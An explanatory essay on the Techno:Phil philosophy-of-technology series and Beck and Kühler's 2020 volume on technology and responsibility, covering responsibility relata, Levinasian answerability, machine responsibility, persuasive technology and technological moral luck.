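# The Techno:Phil book series and Beck and Kühler's "Technology, Anthropology, and Dimensions of Responsibility"

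## What are the series and the book, and what problem do the editors set?

Techno:Phil – Aktuelle Herausforderungen der Technikphilosophie ("current challenges in the philosophy of technology") is an academic book series from J.B. Metzler, a German imprint of Springer Nature. Philosophers of technology study what technology is, how it changes human life and which uses of it people can justify. The first volume, *Technology, Anthropology, and Dimensions of Responsibility*, appeared in February 2020. Its editors, the German philosophers Birgit Beck and Michael Kühler, gathered thirteen chapters on how technology affects human responsibility and the way people see themselves as responsible.

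### The series and its editors

According to the statement of aims at the front of volume 9, Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich's *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (2024), the series covers the philosophical analysis and evaluation of technology and of people's enthusiasm for it or rejection of it. The series editors want philosophers to take on the conceptual and ethical challenges facing their field, and to pass criticism back to engineers and into everyday practice. The volumes come out in German and English.

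Four philosophers edit the series. In 2024 they were Birgit Beck of the Technische Universität Berlin, Bruno Gransche of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs of the research centre in Jülich, and Janina Loh of Stiftung Liebenau, a charitable foundation in southern Germany. Falling Walls' *Birgit Beck*, a biographical note from a Berlin science foundation, lists the same four as series editors for the 2020 volume. Kühler co-edited that volume but is not a series editor.

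Volume 2, Loh and Coeckelbergh's *Feminist Philosophy of Technology* (2019), went online on the last day of 2019, seven weeks before volume 1. Its fifteen chapters deal with robots, reproduction and health care, art, work, politics and law, and the last part covers topics from ecofeminism to critical posthumanism, a school whose members question the human being's place at the centre of philosophy. Volume 9 is about devices that connect to the brain. Three of its nine chapters are about responsibility, the theme of volume 1, and they cover culpability and brain-computer interfaces, responsibility for speech that a prosthesis helps to produce, and blame in medicine. By 2024 the series had reached volume 10, Gransche, Bellon and Nähr-Wagener's *Technik sozialisieren?* (2024), a bilingual collection on what it would take for technical systems to be socially appropriate.

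When volume 1 appeared, Beck was an assistant professor and headed the department for ethics and philosophy of technology at the Technische Universität Berlin. She works on the ethical and social implications of new technologies, including biotechnology. Kühler taught at the universities of Münster and Twente, and in November 2020 he joined an academy for responsible research at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. *Michael Kühler*, his profile from 4TU, the Dutch federation of technical universities, lists personal autonomy, metaethics and the theory of action among his interests. It also lists a 2013 book on whether a moral demand can be valid when nobody can meet it, which is close to the question of whether people can be responsible for what they do not control.

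### Looking back and looking ahead

The volume uses "responsibility" in two senses throughout. Retrospective responsibility means being answerable for something already done or brought about, while prospective responsibility means having the task of seeing to something in the future. In the book's second chapter, *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) associate retrospective responsibility with guilt and prospective responsibility with duty, though they add that prospective responsibility and duty are not synonyms. A thief is retrospectively responsible for a theft. Self-driving cars raise prospective questions, to be settled before anyone has an accident, about who should make which decisions on the road and how occupants, owners and engineers should divide the responsibility.

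Beck had already written about how the prospective sense gained ground. Bayertz and Beck (2015), in *Soziale Verantwortung* ("social responsibility"), begin with what they call the classical model, which moral and legal thinkers worked out long before the noun "responsibility" became common in the second half of the nineteenth century. On this model responsibility links at least four things:

- an object, which is always a human action or omission together with its bad consequences;
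- a subject, who is a rational individual;
- a system of norms, by which people judge the consequences bad;
- an authority that demands an answer, for which the court of law is the pattern.

Coeckelbergh and Loh count a fifth place, the person towards whom someone is responsible.

Moral responsibility depends mainly on conditions the individual must meet: they must have caused the harm, acted voluntarily, and been in a position to foresee the result. Someone who fails one of these conditions has an excuse. A person who can plausibly say they could not have foreseen the harm still caused it, but is not morally to blame. Norms can also remove blame. A teacher who fails a weak pupil knowingly harms the pupil, but nobody calls the teacher to account for it.

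Bayertz and Beck use the steam engine to show how industrial technology strained this model. Nineteenth-century engineers built machines for ever higher pressures, and accidents with many dead and injured became more frequent. Often nobody could trace an explosion to a particular act or omission. Nobody had intended it, and the people at the machine could not have predicted it. They worked in groups, so one person's mistake was often not enough to cause the disaster. Anyone could be a victim, including people with no connection to the works. The harm was plain and a human enterprise had produced it, but every condition that the classical model places on the subject was in doubt.

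Governments wanted the benefits of such machines, so instead of banning them they accepted the risks and changed the rules on who pays. Under strict liability, the operator of a dangerous installation compensates the victims even if not at fault, and the authorities license the installation only if its public risk is acceptable given its public benefit. Compensation still comes after the damage. As the classical model became less able to handle problems of this size, a forward-looking idea developed alongside it, which Bayertz and Beck call *Vorsorgeverantwortung*, roughly the responsibility to take precautions. They regard it as the source of the modern understanding of responsibility, which early theorists such as the sociologist Max Weber then shaped.

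Bayertz and Beck insist that the classical model of responsibility, with its focus on blame, is still valid, though no longer for every case. They also point out that people blame one another partly to prevent a repetition, so even retrospective responsibility also concerns the future.

### The problem the editors set

J.B. Metzler's description of Beck and Kühler's volume starts from the maxim "With great power comes great responsibility" and sets out a two-sided problem.

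On one side, responsibility is growing, as people now count as responsible for many things that not long ago would have been considered fate. The description gives two reasons, growing technological power and growing knowledge of its impact. Both matter under the classical model because people can be excused if they could do nothing about an outcome or could not have known about it. New techniques remove the first excuse, and better knowledge removes the second. Reproductive technology, for example, is one of the fields the description mentions. A couple who once could only wait to see whether their child had inherited a disease may now be able to take a test, and they are responsible for that decision even if they choose not to take it.

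On the other side, people risk losing responsibility for their own behaviour. The examples are genome editing and neuroprosthetics (devices that connect to the nervous system and replace or support one of its functions). If a patient with a brain implant begins to gamble recklessly, friends or a court might conclude that the implant, not the patient, is responsible. If people routinely talked like this, they would be giving up the traditional view that people are answerable for what they do.

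A single technology can raise both difficulties. When doctors edit the genome of an embryo, they and the parents become responsible for traits that used to be left to chance. The person who grows from that embryo may later wonder how far those traits, and the conduct that results from them, are his or her own. The description puts genome editing among the threats and reproductive technology among the cases of expansion, but editing an embryo's genome is an example of both technologies.

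Metzler says only that traditional notions are in danger if people deem the technology responsible in place of the person. But people could be wrong about that, and the implant isn't responsible just because the patient isn't. On the classical model, a patient whose implant malfunctions unforeseeably has an excuse. The implant still can't answer a question or respond to criticism, so it is responsible only in the loose sense in which people call lightning "responsible" for a house fire. Responsibility might pass to a manufacturer or a surgeon, or nobody might bear it. The harder question is probably what happens to the responsibility the patient loses, and a choice between only the person and the technology tends to hide that question.

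A different doubt concerns the line between person and device. In the introduction to *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, Heinrichs describes how ethicists long treated brain implants chiefly as a possible danger to autonomy and personal identity. Only a few pointed out that the diseases being treated can damage both much more, so a device may preserve a patient's capacity to decide. Heinrichs then turns to theories of situated cognition, which hold that thinking depends on the body, tools and surroundings as well as the brain. Some of these theorists hold that a tool can become part of the thinking itself. If they are right about a given implant, its contribution to an action is not automatically foreign to the person, and one would need a further reason to exclude it from what the person is responsible for. The device's involvement alone would then not settle a case, though a malfunction still looks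 like an excuse.

### Why an account of human beings comes into it

The "anthropology" in the title of Beck and Kühler's book means philosophical anthropology, the study of what human beings are and how they understand themselves, rather than the ethnographic discipline. The German National Library files the book under the keywords philosophical anthropology, ethics, responsibility and new technology.

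According to the publisher's description, the ethical debate about expanding responsibility "intertwines" with the task of finding an adequate concept of personal responsibility and an adequate view of ourselves. This is presumably because anyone who tells doctors, engineers or parents that they must now answer for more assumes that they understand what they are doing, can foresee some of the results and can act otherwise. If technology casts doubt on that assumption, there may be nobody to whom the call for more responsibility can apply. A theory of human nature, in turn, does not settle who should be responsible for a particular task, such as inspecting a boiler.

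Bayertz and Beck's history lends some support to joining the two perspectives. They distinguish two lines of thought that made responsibility a central concept from the nineteenth century onwards. One was practical and dealt with accidents and liability. The other began with the success of the natural sciences, which seemed to leave little room for freedom in a world of causes. Some writers concluded that nobody is responsible for anything. Others replied by making responsibility the mark of human existence. Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, wrote that human beings are condemned to be free and responsible for the world and for themselves. Bayertz and Beck followed only the practical line in 2015, while the 2020 volume includes both perspectives.

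The same history provides an objection to this pairing. Lawmakers introduced strict liability without first settling whether human beings are free, and it worked because the operator's state of mind did not matter. Compensation and much of safety regulation therefore do not require an anthropology. But whether the gambling patient deserves blame depends on what the patient understood and could control, which cannot be settled through insurance. The editors' pairing is thus most convincing where someone's guilt is at stake, and less so where the task is to divide costs and precautions.

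It is also dangerous to rush from a changed picture of the human being to new policy, because the picture alone does not settle what the policy should be. Heinrichs recalls the debate over "neuro-determinism", the thesis that events in the brain fully determine what people think and do. Some of its advocates called for reforms of schools and criminal punishment based on supposed findings in neuroscience. Heinrichs judges that these calls were mostly simplified inferences and seldom rested on a systematic analysis of law or education.

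### How the book is arranged

After an eight-page introduction by Beck and Kühler, the chapters fill 191 pages in two parts, "Responsibility in Action" and "Responsibility for Actions". The headings suggest a contrast between exercising responsibility while acting and answering for particular acts, but this reading is tentative because it rests on the headings alone. The contrast would not match the distinction between prospective and retrospective responsibility, because a person can be responsible for an action that has not yet happened.

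The opening chapters offer opposing proposals for the concept of responsibility. Gil (2020), in *Responsiveness and Liability*, proposes dropping it or keeping only the two notions in his title, and Coeckelbergh and Loh then propose rebuilding it. Di Nucci and Grote (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Control*, discuss decisions that involve algorithms. Both editors also contribute a chapter. Beck writes about persuasive technology, which is designed to change its users' attitudes or behaviour, and Kühler writes about people who let a navigation system or a similar aid decide for them. Other subjects include genome editing, the handling of dangerous scientific knowledge, environmental ethics and moral enhancement, which is the attempt to make people morally better by technical or medical means.

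## Does technology call for a new concept of responsibility, or for none?

Accidents with steam engines led people to add a forward-looking sense to responsibility, and the word has gained more senses since. Gil thinks it now has too many to be useful. In his chapter's abstract, he calls the concept too general, too vague and often ideologically loaded. He wants philosophers either to give it up or to keep only two notions from its core, responsiveness and liability. The abstract doesn't define either term. Gil cites books on reasons for action by Rüdiger Bittner and T. M. Scanlon and an introduction to criminal justice, so responsiveness probably means responding to reasons, and liability probably means being open to a penalty or a claim for damages.

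The ambiguity of "responsible" understandably bothers him. Someone who says that a company is responsible for a reservoir may mean that the company built it, has to maintain it, must pay if it bursts, or deserves blame because it did burst. Without the word, the speaker would have to specify which of these they meant.

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) finds three dimensions of responsibility in the philosophical literature. These are authorship of an action and liability for it, a duty of care for some task, and an obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons. Gil's two notions seem to cover liability and justification. The duty of care, which is prospective, does not obviously fit either, though Gil could reply that the word "duty" is enough for it. Coeckelbergh and Loh, by contrast, think people need the word "responsibility"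 in exactly those cases where talk of duty and guilt falls short because many people are involved and the chain of command is hard to make out. That is a good reason to keep the word as a heading for a set of questions, but a weaker reason to think that a single concept lies behind them.

### The book thief and the self-driving car

Coeckelbergh and Loh start from a minimal definition in three parts. A responsible person is answerable, so others can ask them to explain themselves. The concept is also normative, since someone who calls a person responsible for a killing wants that person to explain it and accept guilt. Finally, responsible people have a certain psychological make-up. They are autonomous, can feel that a demand is meant for them, and can judge and reflect.

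Coeckelbergh and Loh derive from this definition five places, or relata, in a full statement of responsibility. Their example is a thief who has stolen a book. They discuss the self-driving car only briefly and list candidates only for the subject, but the other four places are not hard to work out.

| Place | Question | Stolen book | Fatal crash of a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who is responsible? | The thief | Occupant, owner, engineers, manufacturer or regulator |
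| Object | For what? | The theft | The death, or some earlier decision about design or use |
| Authority | To whom? | The judge | A criminal court, a civil court or a safety agency |
| Addressee | Towards whom? | The book's owner | The victim and the victim's family |
| Norms | By which standards? | The criminal code | Traffic law, product law, moral norms |

They consider the addressee the most underestimated of the five. In a theft, the primary addressee is the owner, who is the reason anyone calls the thief to account. The other citizens, whom the law against theft protects, are secondary addressees.

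A subject also needs three groups of capacities: communication, autonomy and judgement. Autonomy includes knowing the consequences of an action and its context, being a person, and having some scope of influence. Judgement covers reflection and rationality, as well as dealings between people such as promising and trusting. All of these capacities come in degrees, so responsibility does too.

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, discusses the March 2018 accident in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The software seems to have treated the pedestrian as a false positive. Coeckelbergh's candidates for responsibility are the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the user, the pedestrian and the state of Arizona as regulator. Each of these possible subjects of responsibility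 may be only partly qualified. All the people involved can communicate and judge, but a user may have too little time to intervene, and a developer may not know where others will later use the code. Such a user or developer lacks part of what Coeckelbergh and Loh count under autonomy.

The object of responsibility depends on the subject. A user might answer for not watching the road, a manufacturer for a sensor and a regulator for a permit, and it may be that nobody answers for the death as a whole. Some places in the responsibility relation may really be empty, mostly before any accident has happened. Engineers who decide how a car should weigh its passengers' safety against a pedestrian's may not have to explain the choice to any authority. A traffic rule addressed to "the driver" gives no guidance if nobody is driving. The addressee is easier to find, since after a crash the family can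 demand an answer on the victim's behalf, and before it the addressees are everyone who might be on the road.

These gaps look more like faults in institutions than in the concept of responsibility. A legislature can appoint an authority or write a norm, and the five places are useful because they show where it needs to do so.

### Why not repair the old concept?

Coeckelbergh and Loh think the trouble goes deeper. On the traditional view, they say, one decides who or what can occupy any of the five places by looking for the right properties. They see three problems with this:

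- Machines, algorithms and combinations of people and machines have become candidates for the subject. People almost intuitively treat them as responsible even though they lack the capacities.
- Sometimes it is clear who is responsible and for what, but there is no authority, addressee or norm, and the traditional concept then gives no adequate answer.
- The concept became popular in the age of nation states and early industry, and suits actions of moderate reach. No small and well-defined group is responsible for climate change, or for what happens on financial markets that run on algorithms.

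Coeckelbergh and Loh reject two ways of repairing the concept. The first repair changes its places. Some writers put a network or a collective where the individual subject used to be, and some seem to drop the subject and call only "the system" responsible. Coeckelbergh and Loh argue that the minimal definition already implies exactly these five places, so anyone who accepts the definition and then removes a place is inconsistent. The second repair changes the list of capacities, but the concept would then fail again for whatever lacked the capacities on the new list.

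It is hard to believe that the origin of the word settles how many places responsibility has, since Loh's article *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) mentions theorists who count anything from two to seven. Coeckelbergh and Loh also allow from the start that the subject may be a collective, so replacing the driver with a company still leaves a subject. Their argument works better against writers who drop the subject altogether. Loh is sceptical of those writers in the 2019 article too, because a concept of responsibility without a subject could hardly bring order to a confusing situation.

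The same article offers a solution that works fairly well for the car. Loh published both texts as Janina Loh, but phil.cologne's festival biography, *About Toni Loh*, gives Loh's present name and the pronoun "they". They borrow the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser's idea of a "responsibility network", in which each party is responsible to the extent that it has the capacities, and one party can be the subject of one responsibility and the authority for another. Nobody can answer for road traffic as a whole, so Loh divides it into smaller objects, such as the design of streets or the preparation of young drivers for moral problems on the road. The car cannot be a subject, since there are better qualified humans, but it can be an object of responsibility and perhaps an addressee. This solution keeps the traditional five places and deals with much of the trouble over subjects and gaps, though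 it leaves open how large each party's share is.

### Starting from the other

In their joint chapter, Coeckelbergh and Loh instead shift the emphasis from the agent's capacities to answerability. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, among others, had already moved partly in this direction, writing that people are responsible when another person or body holds them responsible within a social practice. Coeckelbergh and Loh object that such accounts still begin with the agent and treat "responsible to whom?" as one question among several.

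They find a more thorough alternative in the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom responsibility begins with the other person. The other's "face", meaning how the other appears to us in an actual encounter, makes a demand on us that we cannot escape. The demand comes before any free decision to accept it or reasoning about it. Suppose a cyclist is lying injured next to a self-driving car. On this view, a passenger should help before working out whether the software caused the fall, because the cyclist needs help and the passenger is there. People may still discuss the conditions of responsibility, but only afterwards.

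Coeckelbergh and Loh's other step draws on Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science who questioned the sharp division between humans and things. This raises the questions of whether a non-human can be responsible and whether humans can be answerable to one. Coeckelbergh and Loh say they are not sure that machines can be responsible in any of the senses they discuss. Their main claim is that animals, things and hybrids such as cyborgs may be among those to whom people are answerable. Since things cannot speak, humans have to represent them.

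How new this is depends on what "answerable to" means. In the example of the stolen book, the thief answers *to* the judge, who is the authority, and *towards* the owner, who is the addressee. Loh argues in the 2019 article that theorists often confuse the two, that an addressee needs none of the capacities that a subject or an authority needs, and that even a violated norm can be an addressee. If that is right, the traditional scheme already allowed animals and machines to be addressees, and the step from Latour adds new members to an existing category. The joint chapter describes the tradition as requiring certain properties of addressees as well, and the case for a radical break relies on that description. Making a river or a car an *authority* would certainly be radical, but neither can listen to an answer or judge it, so humans would have to do that too.

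### Can a machine bear responsibility?

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots could not be morally responsible even in principle, because they are products of engineering and so cannot be autonomous in the way that moral responsibility requires. A critic could reply that people do not choose the upbringing that forms their judgement either, so the argument needs some further difference between education and engineering.

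Loh's article treats the question as one of degree. It draws on Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who propose to treat a machine *as if* it had a capacity when its behaviour serves the same function. Loh applies this to two early robots. Kismet could babble and move its ears, eyes and lips, and Loh compares calling it responsible to calling an infant or an animal responsible. Cog learned by trial and error that a toy car rolls only when pushed from the front or back, and Loh likens it to a very young child. Loh concludes that nobody can yet ascribe full responsibility to artificial systems. Far more complex machines might one day relate to their designers as almost grown-up children do to their parents, and could then relieve the designers of some of their responsibility, but never all of it.

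Communication is no longer the obvious obstacle, since current language models can give fluent reasons for what they do, although it is less clear that those reasons explain their behaviour. Loh's more demanding requirements are the abilities to form one's own ultimate ends and to reflect on one's own moral principles, both of which Loh is inclined to reserve for humans.

A machine might also share in responsibility without bearing any alone. Loh discusses an example from F. Allan Hanson in which two people want to kill someone, one of them chases the victim into the street, and a car runs the victim over. Hanson ascribes the killing to the two people and the car together, but adds that such a group must include a human, because only humans have a will. Loh finds this inconsistent, since it brings back the individual capacities that Hanson wanted to leave behind. Still, Hanson's condition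 is hard to give up, because without the two people's intention to kill, the same collision might be just an accident.

In his 2019 article, Coeckelbergh assumes for the sake of argument that artificial systems lack freedom and awareness. He calls them "a-responsible", meaning that they can be neither responsible nor irresponsible, but he does not say whether this is a metaphysical truth or a social convention. If so, humans have to answer for what the machines do, and we still need to determine which humans.

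### Who pays, and who speaks for a thing?

Coeckelbergh and Loh believe that Levinas removes this last difficulty. For each person who asks who is responsible, the answer is "I am", and the right thing to do is respond instead of looking for someone to blame. After the Arizona crash, an engineer, a manager at Uber and a state official could each have said this and meant it. They might have helped the family, opened their files and changed how they worked, which would have been valuable. But the family still would not know who owed them compensation, and a prosecutor would not know whom to charge. This approach also doesn't help with people who keep quiet, and Coeckelbergh himself points out that parties to an accident may have an interest in misrepresenting their part in it.

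Lawmakers and courts can decide who pays for damage by other means. BBVA OpenMind's *Technology and the Burden of Responsibility* traces strict liability to cases such as Rylands v. Fletcher, in which the House of Lords in 1868 held a mill owner liable for damage he had neither intended nor caused by negligence. This is probably liability in Gil's sense, and it does not depend on an encounter with anyone's face. Blame does depend on knowledge and control, so deciding who deserves it still requires considering the traditional capacities. Coeckelbergh and Loh can accept this, since they only postpone such questions, but then "I am responsible" is advice on how to act when someone needs an answer and does not replace a theory of liability or blame.

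Coeckelbergh's own articles point to this more modest reading. In his 2019 article, he keeps the old conditions of control and knowledge and adds the person affected, whom he calls the "responsibility patient". One of his examples is a judge who relies on software to estimate whether an offender will reoffend but cannot explain the estimate. She does not fully know what she is doing, and she fails the offender, who is entitled to a reason. Coeckelbergh requires the system to be clear enough for a human to give other humans the reasons they need, but not to be completely transparent or to do the explaining itself. In *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2021), he treats relational responsibility as an aspect of moral responsibility, while noting that Levinas's version would change the whole account of moral responsibility.

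Gil could also draw on the 2021 article, in which Coeckelbergh adds a "narrative responsibility" to make sense of events, for instance by telling a story about a plane crash that helps the bereaved to cope. He grants that technology takes part in making sense of things, but holds that humans have the final responsibility for doing so. He also says that this responsibility is not strictly a moral duty, and not really something one can blame people for. Gil could fairly ask why it then counts as responsibility.

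Coeckelbergh and Loh anticipate the objection that rocks do not demand anything. They reply that there may be no ethical encounter with a particular rock, and that philosophers and societies can and probably must argue about who or what is an addressee. They insist only that this argument comes after the experience. Humans keep a special role in their account because they voice the concerns of things.

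This order is risky where companies design the experience. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) raises the problem for "social AI", systems built to evoke moral responses by showing traits and forms of interaction that people value in one another. If such appearances can mislead, people need further grounds for deciding which relations confer moral status. Coeckelbergh and Loh could say that the later debate supplies those grounds, but that debate would probably be about properties such as the ability to suffer, which would only delay the question they wanted to avoid. If the debate could not overrule the experience, a manufacturer could create new addressees by giving its products big eyes and a friendly voice. Representation has a similar weakness, since Coeckelbergh and Loh do not say who may speak for a robot, and its manufacturer would probably be the first to claim that role.

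Coeckelbergh and Loh's account also has trouble with people who never meet. One of Coeckelbergh's examples is a developer who writes an algorithm for financial transactions and does not know that the trades push up food prices for people elsewhere. Those people have a serious complaint, but the developer never sees them. Coeckelbergh and Loh admit that their account, like the traditional one, centres on the person and does not easily scale to global or collective cases. They suggest that it may need to draw on theories of collective responsibility or a more abstract, Kantian ethics, but they leave open how these would fit together. They also ask whether a face can show itself through technology. They treat these as topics for further research, not reasons to give up the approach, but distant and collective effects were one of their three reasons for wanting a new concept.

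Answerability probably applies more widely in Coeckelbergh's more modest form. A law can require a bank to explain a refused loan to a customer no employee has met, and others can ask for the explanation if the customer cannot. But in high-frequency trading or automated missile defence, decisions come too fast for anyone to ask "Why?" in time, and Coeckelbergh thinks societies should consider whether to allow that degree of automation at all.

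## Are people still responsible when technology guides or makes their decisions?

A trading algorithm can act before anyone has time to question it, but most devices that guide everyday decisions leave people time to do so. A driver could ask why her navigation system is sending her left, or a runner why his watch counts ten thousand steps as a good day. People seldom ask, partly because they bought the device to avoid having to think about it. Three chapters of Beck and Kühler's volume bear on how this affects their responsibility.

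### Treating adults like children

In *Infantilisation through Technology*, her chapter on persuasive technology, Beck cites the philosopher Andreas Spahn, who places persuasion between argument and manipulation. Arguing is ethically unproblematic but often fails to convince people, while manipulation and coercion often succeed but seem wrong without special justification. Bioethicists often use "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean influence by reasons alone, and by that definition a buzzing wristband isn't persuasive.

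One of Beck's examples is the "persuasive mirror", which shows users the foreseeable consequences of their unhealthy habits. Beck compares it to the portrait in Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, which shows a man's moral decline while he stays young and beautiful. A smoker who sees his future face learns something relevant to whether he should smoke, as he might from an argument. But the mirror probably works at least as much through shock, and he can't argue with it.

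In 1999, when such technology was new, King and Tester noted in a survey that remarkably little of it was for self-help, such as breaking bad habits. They expected self-help uses to become more common, and Beck counts forming habits among the technology's main goals today. People commonly assume that these devices are harmless because users apply them to themselves. On this view, the devices are self-administered nudges, which steer people through the way options are presented, without forbidding anything.

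Beck suspects that persuasive technologies have a serious drawback, which she calls infantilisation. Children generally cannot yet look after themselves or work out what to do, so they need help to develop values, understand social norms and act on them. Once people have these capacities, others usually regard them as able to take responsibility for their own lives. According to the chapter's abstract, persuasive technology may treat average, autonomous adults as if they still needed guidance, both on how to do things and on what is worth doing. This might threaten the practice of ascribing responsibility to these adults, whether by others or by themselves. They might also reflect less on what a good life would be for them.

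Users may still be responsible for decisions that technology guides or makes. A man who eats badly because his app did not warn him is still responsible for his diet if he could have thought about it himself. But if he sincerely believes his diet is for the app to manage, he no longer asks the questions that a responsible person asks. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Beck's abstract says only that it might.

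The case for persuasive devices also assumes that people are by nature bad at running their own lives. Beck thinks this view draws partly on research into the limits of human rationality, and suspects it also owes something to the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who in 1940 described the human being as a *Mängelwesen*, a deficient creature. She does not find it self-evident that anyone should accept this description. The volume's interest in philosophical anthropology matters in practice here, because whether a reminder is helpful or insulting depends on whether the user needs it.

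### Who chose the goal?

An obvious reply is that users choose these aids for their own purposes. Planning around one's own weaknesses, for example by setting an alarm clock, is more adult than childish. The philosopher Laura Specker Sullivan follows other commentators in holding that the ethics of persuasive technology depends on the circumstances and the reason for using it, not on the means of influence. If so, a mirror that a smoker buys to help him quit is ethically quite different from the same mirror in his employer's lobby.

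Beck could answer that the goal often comes with the product. She quotes Gary Wolf, a co-founder of the Quantified Self movement, whose members record data about their own bodies and habits. Wolf assumes that tracking devices make people better in every respect, by which he means thin, rich, happy and smart. Beck remarks that this is bad news for scholars, geeks and anyone else who is content with a quiet, unathletic life. She also thinks that such products, like all advertising, first make people think that everyone else has one, rather than ask whether they need one themselves.

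This appeal to choice is strongest where users set the goal themselves and can easily drop it, as with an alarm clock. It is weaker where they have just accepted the manufacturer's goal. Some watches, for example, come with a daily target and display praise when the wearer meets it, though the wearer can change the target.

Beck assumes that her argument holds on both individualist and relational accounts of autonomy. Individualist accounts mainly concern the person's own desires and reflection. Harry Frankfurt, in an essay Beck cites, holds that people have free will when they act on the desires they want to act on. On his account, the same kind of device can help or hinder autonomy. A runner who goes out because of a reminder, and never considers whether running should matter to him, falls short of free will in this sense. But a smoker who wants to be rid of the craving comes closer to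 it if the mirror helps him quit.

Relational theorists hold that people become and remain autonomous through their relationships with others. Catriona Mackenzie's account shows why these theorists might still worry about outside help. She distinguishes three dimensions of autonomy. A blog post on technology by 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities, explains two of them: self-governance, which means making choices in line with one's own values, and self-determination, which depends on external conditions such as political freedom. The third, self-authorisation, means regarding oneself as entitled to decide and to answer for the decision. It depends partly on whether others treat one that way.

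Beck's argument fits self-authorisation best. An app might help a forgetful runner do what he values, while its praise and scolding weaken his sense that the decision is his. The 4TU.Ethics bloggers conclude that technology can support autonomy in some ways and infringe it in others, and that this varies from person to person. If they are right, a device may infantilise its user, and one would have to weigh that against its help with self-governance. *Giving up on autonomy in the name of autonomy* (4TU.Ethics, 2025) criticises AI productivity apps on grounds much like Beck's.

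The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek poses a deeper challenge, because he doubts that there is an independent adult for the device to interfere with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains his view that artefacts are "active mediators" that help shape what people perceive and do. A search engine, for example, influences what people see by ordering its results. Verbeek prefers the term "freedom" to "autonomy", because "autonomy" suggests a person who should be protected from outside influences, whereas he thinks such influences help make people who they are.

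Beck replies that freedom is just as complex and ambiguous, and that readers could easily confuse it with freedom of the will. This is an objection more to Verbeek's choice of word than to his point. A better answer would be that some influences leave people more able to take a stand on them than others. Learning to read changes a person at least as much as a fitness tracker does, but someone who can read is better able to criticise what reading has done to them. Verbeek also thinks a technology's influence is hard to predict, because people can use the same thing in many ways. If so, both Beck's prediction of infantilisation and the designers' promises are uncertain.

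### When following instructions turns out badly

While Beck asks how constant guidance affects people over the years, her co-editor Kühler asks about a single decision that someone makes by following a device. *Technological Moral Luck* (Kühler, 2020) starts with drivers who "blindly" follow a navigation system. They let it take control because they have no time to work out the best route themselves, especially in heavy traffic. When something goes wrong, they may say that the navigation system really made the decision, not them. Kühler considers only cases where a person is still driving and leaves out self-driving cars, where perhaps neither the driver nor the car meets the conditions for responsibility.

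The control principle says that people are morally responsible only for what is under their control. Moral luck occurs when someone is rightly held responsible for something that depends partly on factors beyond their control. Thomas Nagel distinguished four kinds of moral luck, and Kühler explains how technology can affect each of them:

- Luck in results: a phone call reaches someone in time to warn them.
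- Luck in circumstances: a navigation system takes a driver into a situation she would otherwise have missed.
- Luck in character: social media in childhood, a medication or deep brain stimulation affects what sort of person someone becomes.
- Luck in the causes of what people do: a "designer baby" may, if the critics of the practice are right, be less autonomous as a result.

Kühler uses "technological moral luck" for cases in which people lose a morally relevant form of control by relying on technology but are still responsible. He does not mean it as a fifth kind of moral luck. His main claim is that if we still want to hold people responsible when they rely on technology, then the more control the control principle requires, the more their responsibility becomes a matter of luck.

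To take an example that is not Kühler's, suppose Anna and Ben drive equally well and use the same navigation app. Ten minutes apart, the app sends them down a lane that the council has just closed to cars, and both are so used to following it that they miss the sign. Anna meets nobody, but Ben hits a cyclist.

Suppose first that control requires only the ability to notice a reason for stopping and act on it. This is close to the view of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose book Kühler cites. They hold that people control what they do if they act from a process of their own that responds to reasons. Anna and Ben both had this ability, so both controlled their entry into the lane. One can then hold Ben responsible for the injury too, since such signs are meant to prevent injuries, although Anna did the same thing and hurt nobody only by luck.

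If control also requires being able to judge the decision one is acting on, responsibility for choosing the route would already be partly a matter of luck. The app gave the drivers an instruction without any reasons, so they could decide whether to follow it but could hardly judge whether the route was good. If control has to extend to everything the outcome depended on, including the app's map and the cyclist's movements, Ben did not control the injury at all, and anyone who still holds him responsible for it has to accept moral luck.

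A driver with an old paper map could have had the same accident. The technology probably matters partly because people use such devices far more often than they ever used maps, so there are more such cases. The reasons behind its guidance are also harder to understand. A driver can look at a map and see why one road is shorter than another. Kühler points out that the user of a computer system often does not know how it processes information, and that even a user who did would need to translate the calculation into reasons that people can weigh.

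### How to avoid the conclusion

Kühler's problem comes from three claims that cannot all be true:

- People are responsible only for what is under their control.
- People who rely on technology give up control that matters morally.
- They are still responsible for what happens as a result.

One solution is to drop the claim that they are still responsible. Kühler discusses a driver whose brakes fail and who bumps into the car in front. If the driver had neglected the brakes, he may be to blame for their condition, but on a strong version of the control principle he is not also to blame for the collision. Likewise, Anna and Ben would be equally to blame for missing the sign, and Ben would bear no extra blame for the injury.

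This does not free Ben of all responsibility, because he or his insurer may still owe the cyclist compensation. He will probably also feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not. Bernard Williams called it agent-regret, which a person feels after causing harm, perhaps through no fault of their own. Many people will still want to blame Ben more than Anna. Kühler thinks our moral practice makes us hesitate to adopt the strong control principle in full, but he does not call it untenable.

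Others would lower the amount of control that responsibility requires. *Moralischer Zufall und Kontrolle durch Fertigkeiten* (2016), whose title means "moral luck and control through skills",

 argues that the usual understanding of control among opponents of moral luck leads to absurdities. *Moralischer Zufall und Kontrolle durch Fertigkeiten* gives the example of failed and negligent actions, for which that understanding makes responsibility nearly impossible to explain. Anna and Ben did not decide to overlook the sign, yet the oversight is exactly what people would blame them for. If control consists in having a skill, they had it, since both knew how to watch the road while listening to directions.

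This is a good reason not to demand control over everything, but it makes Beck's worry more pressing, because people can lose skills they do not practise. A driver who has followed instructions for twenty years may no longer be able to tell when a route makes no sense, and would then have less control even on this more generous account.

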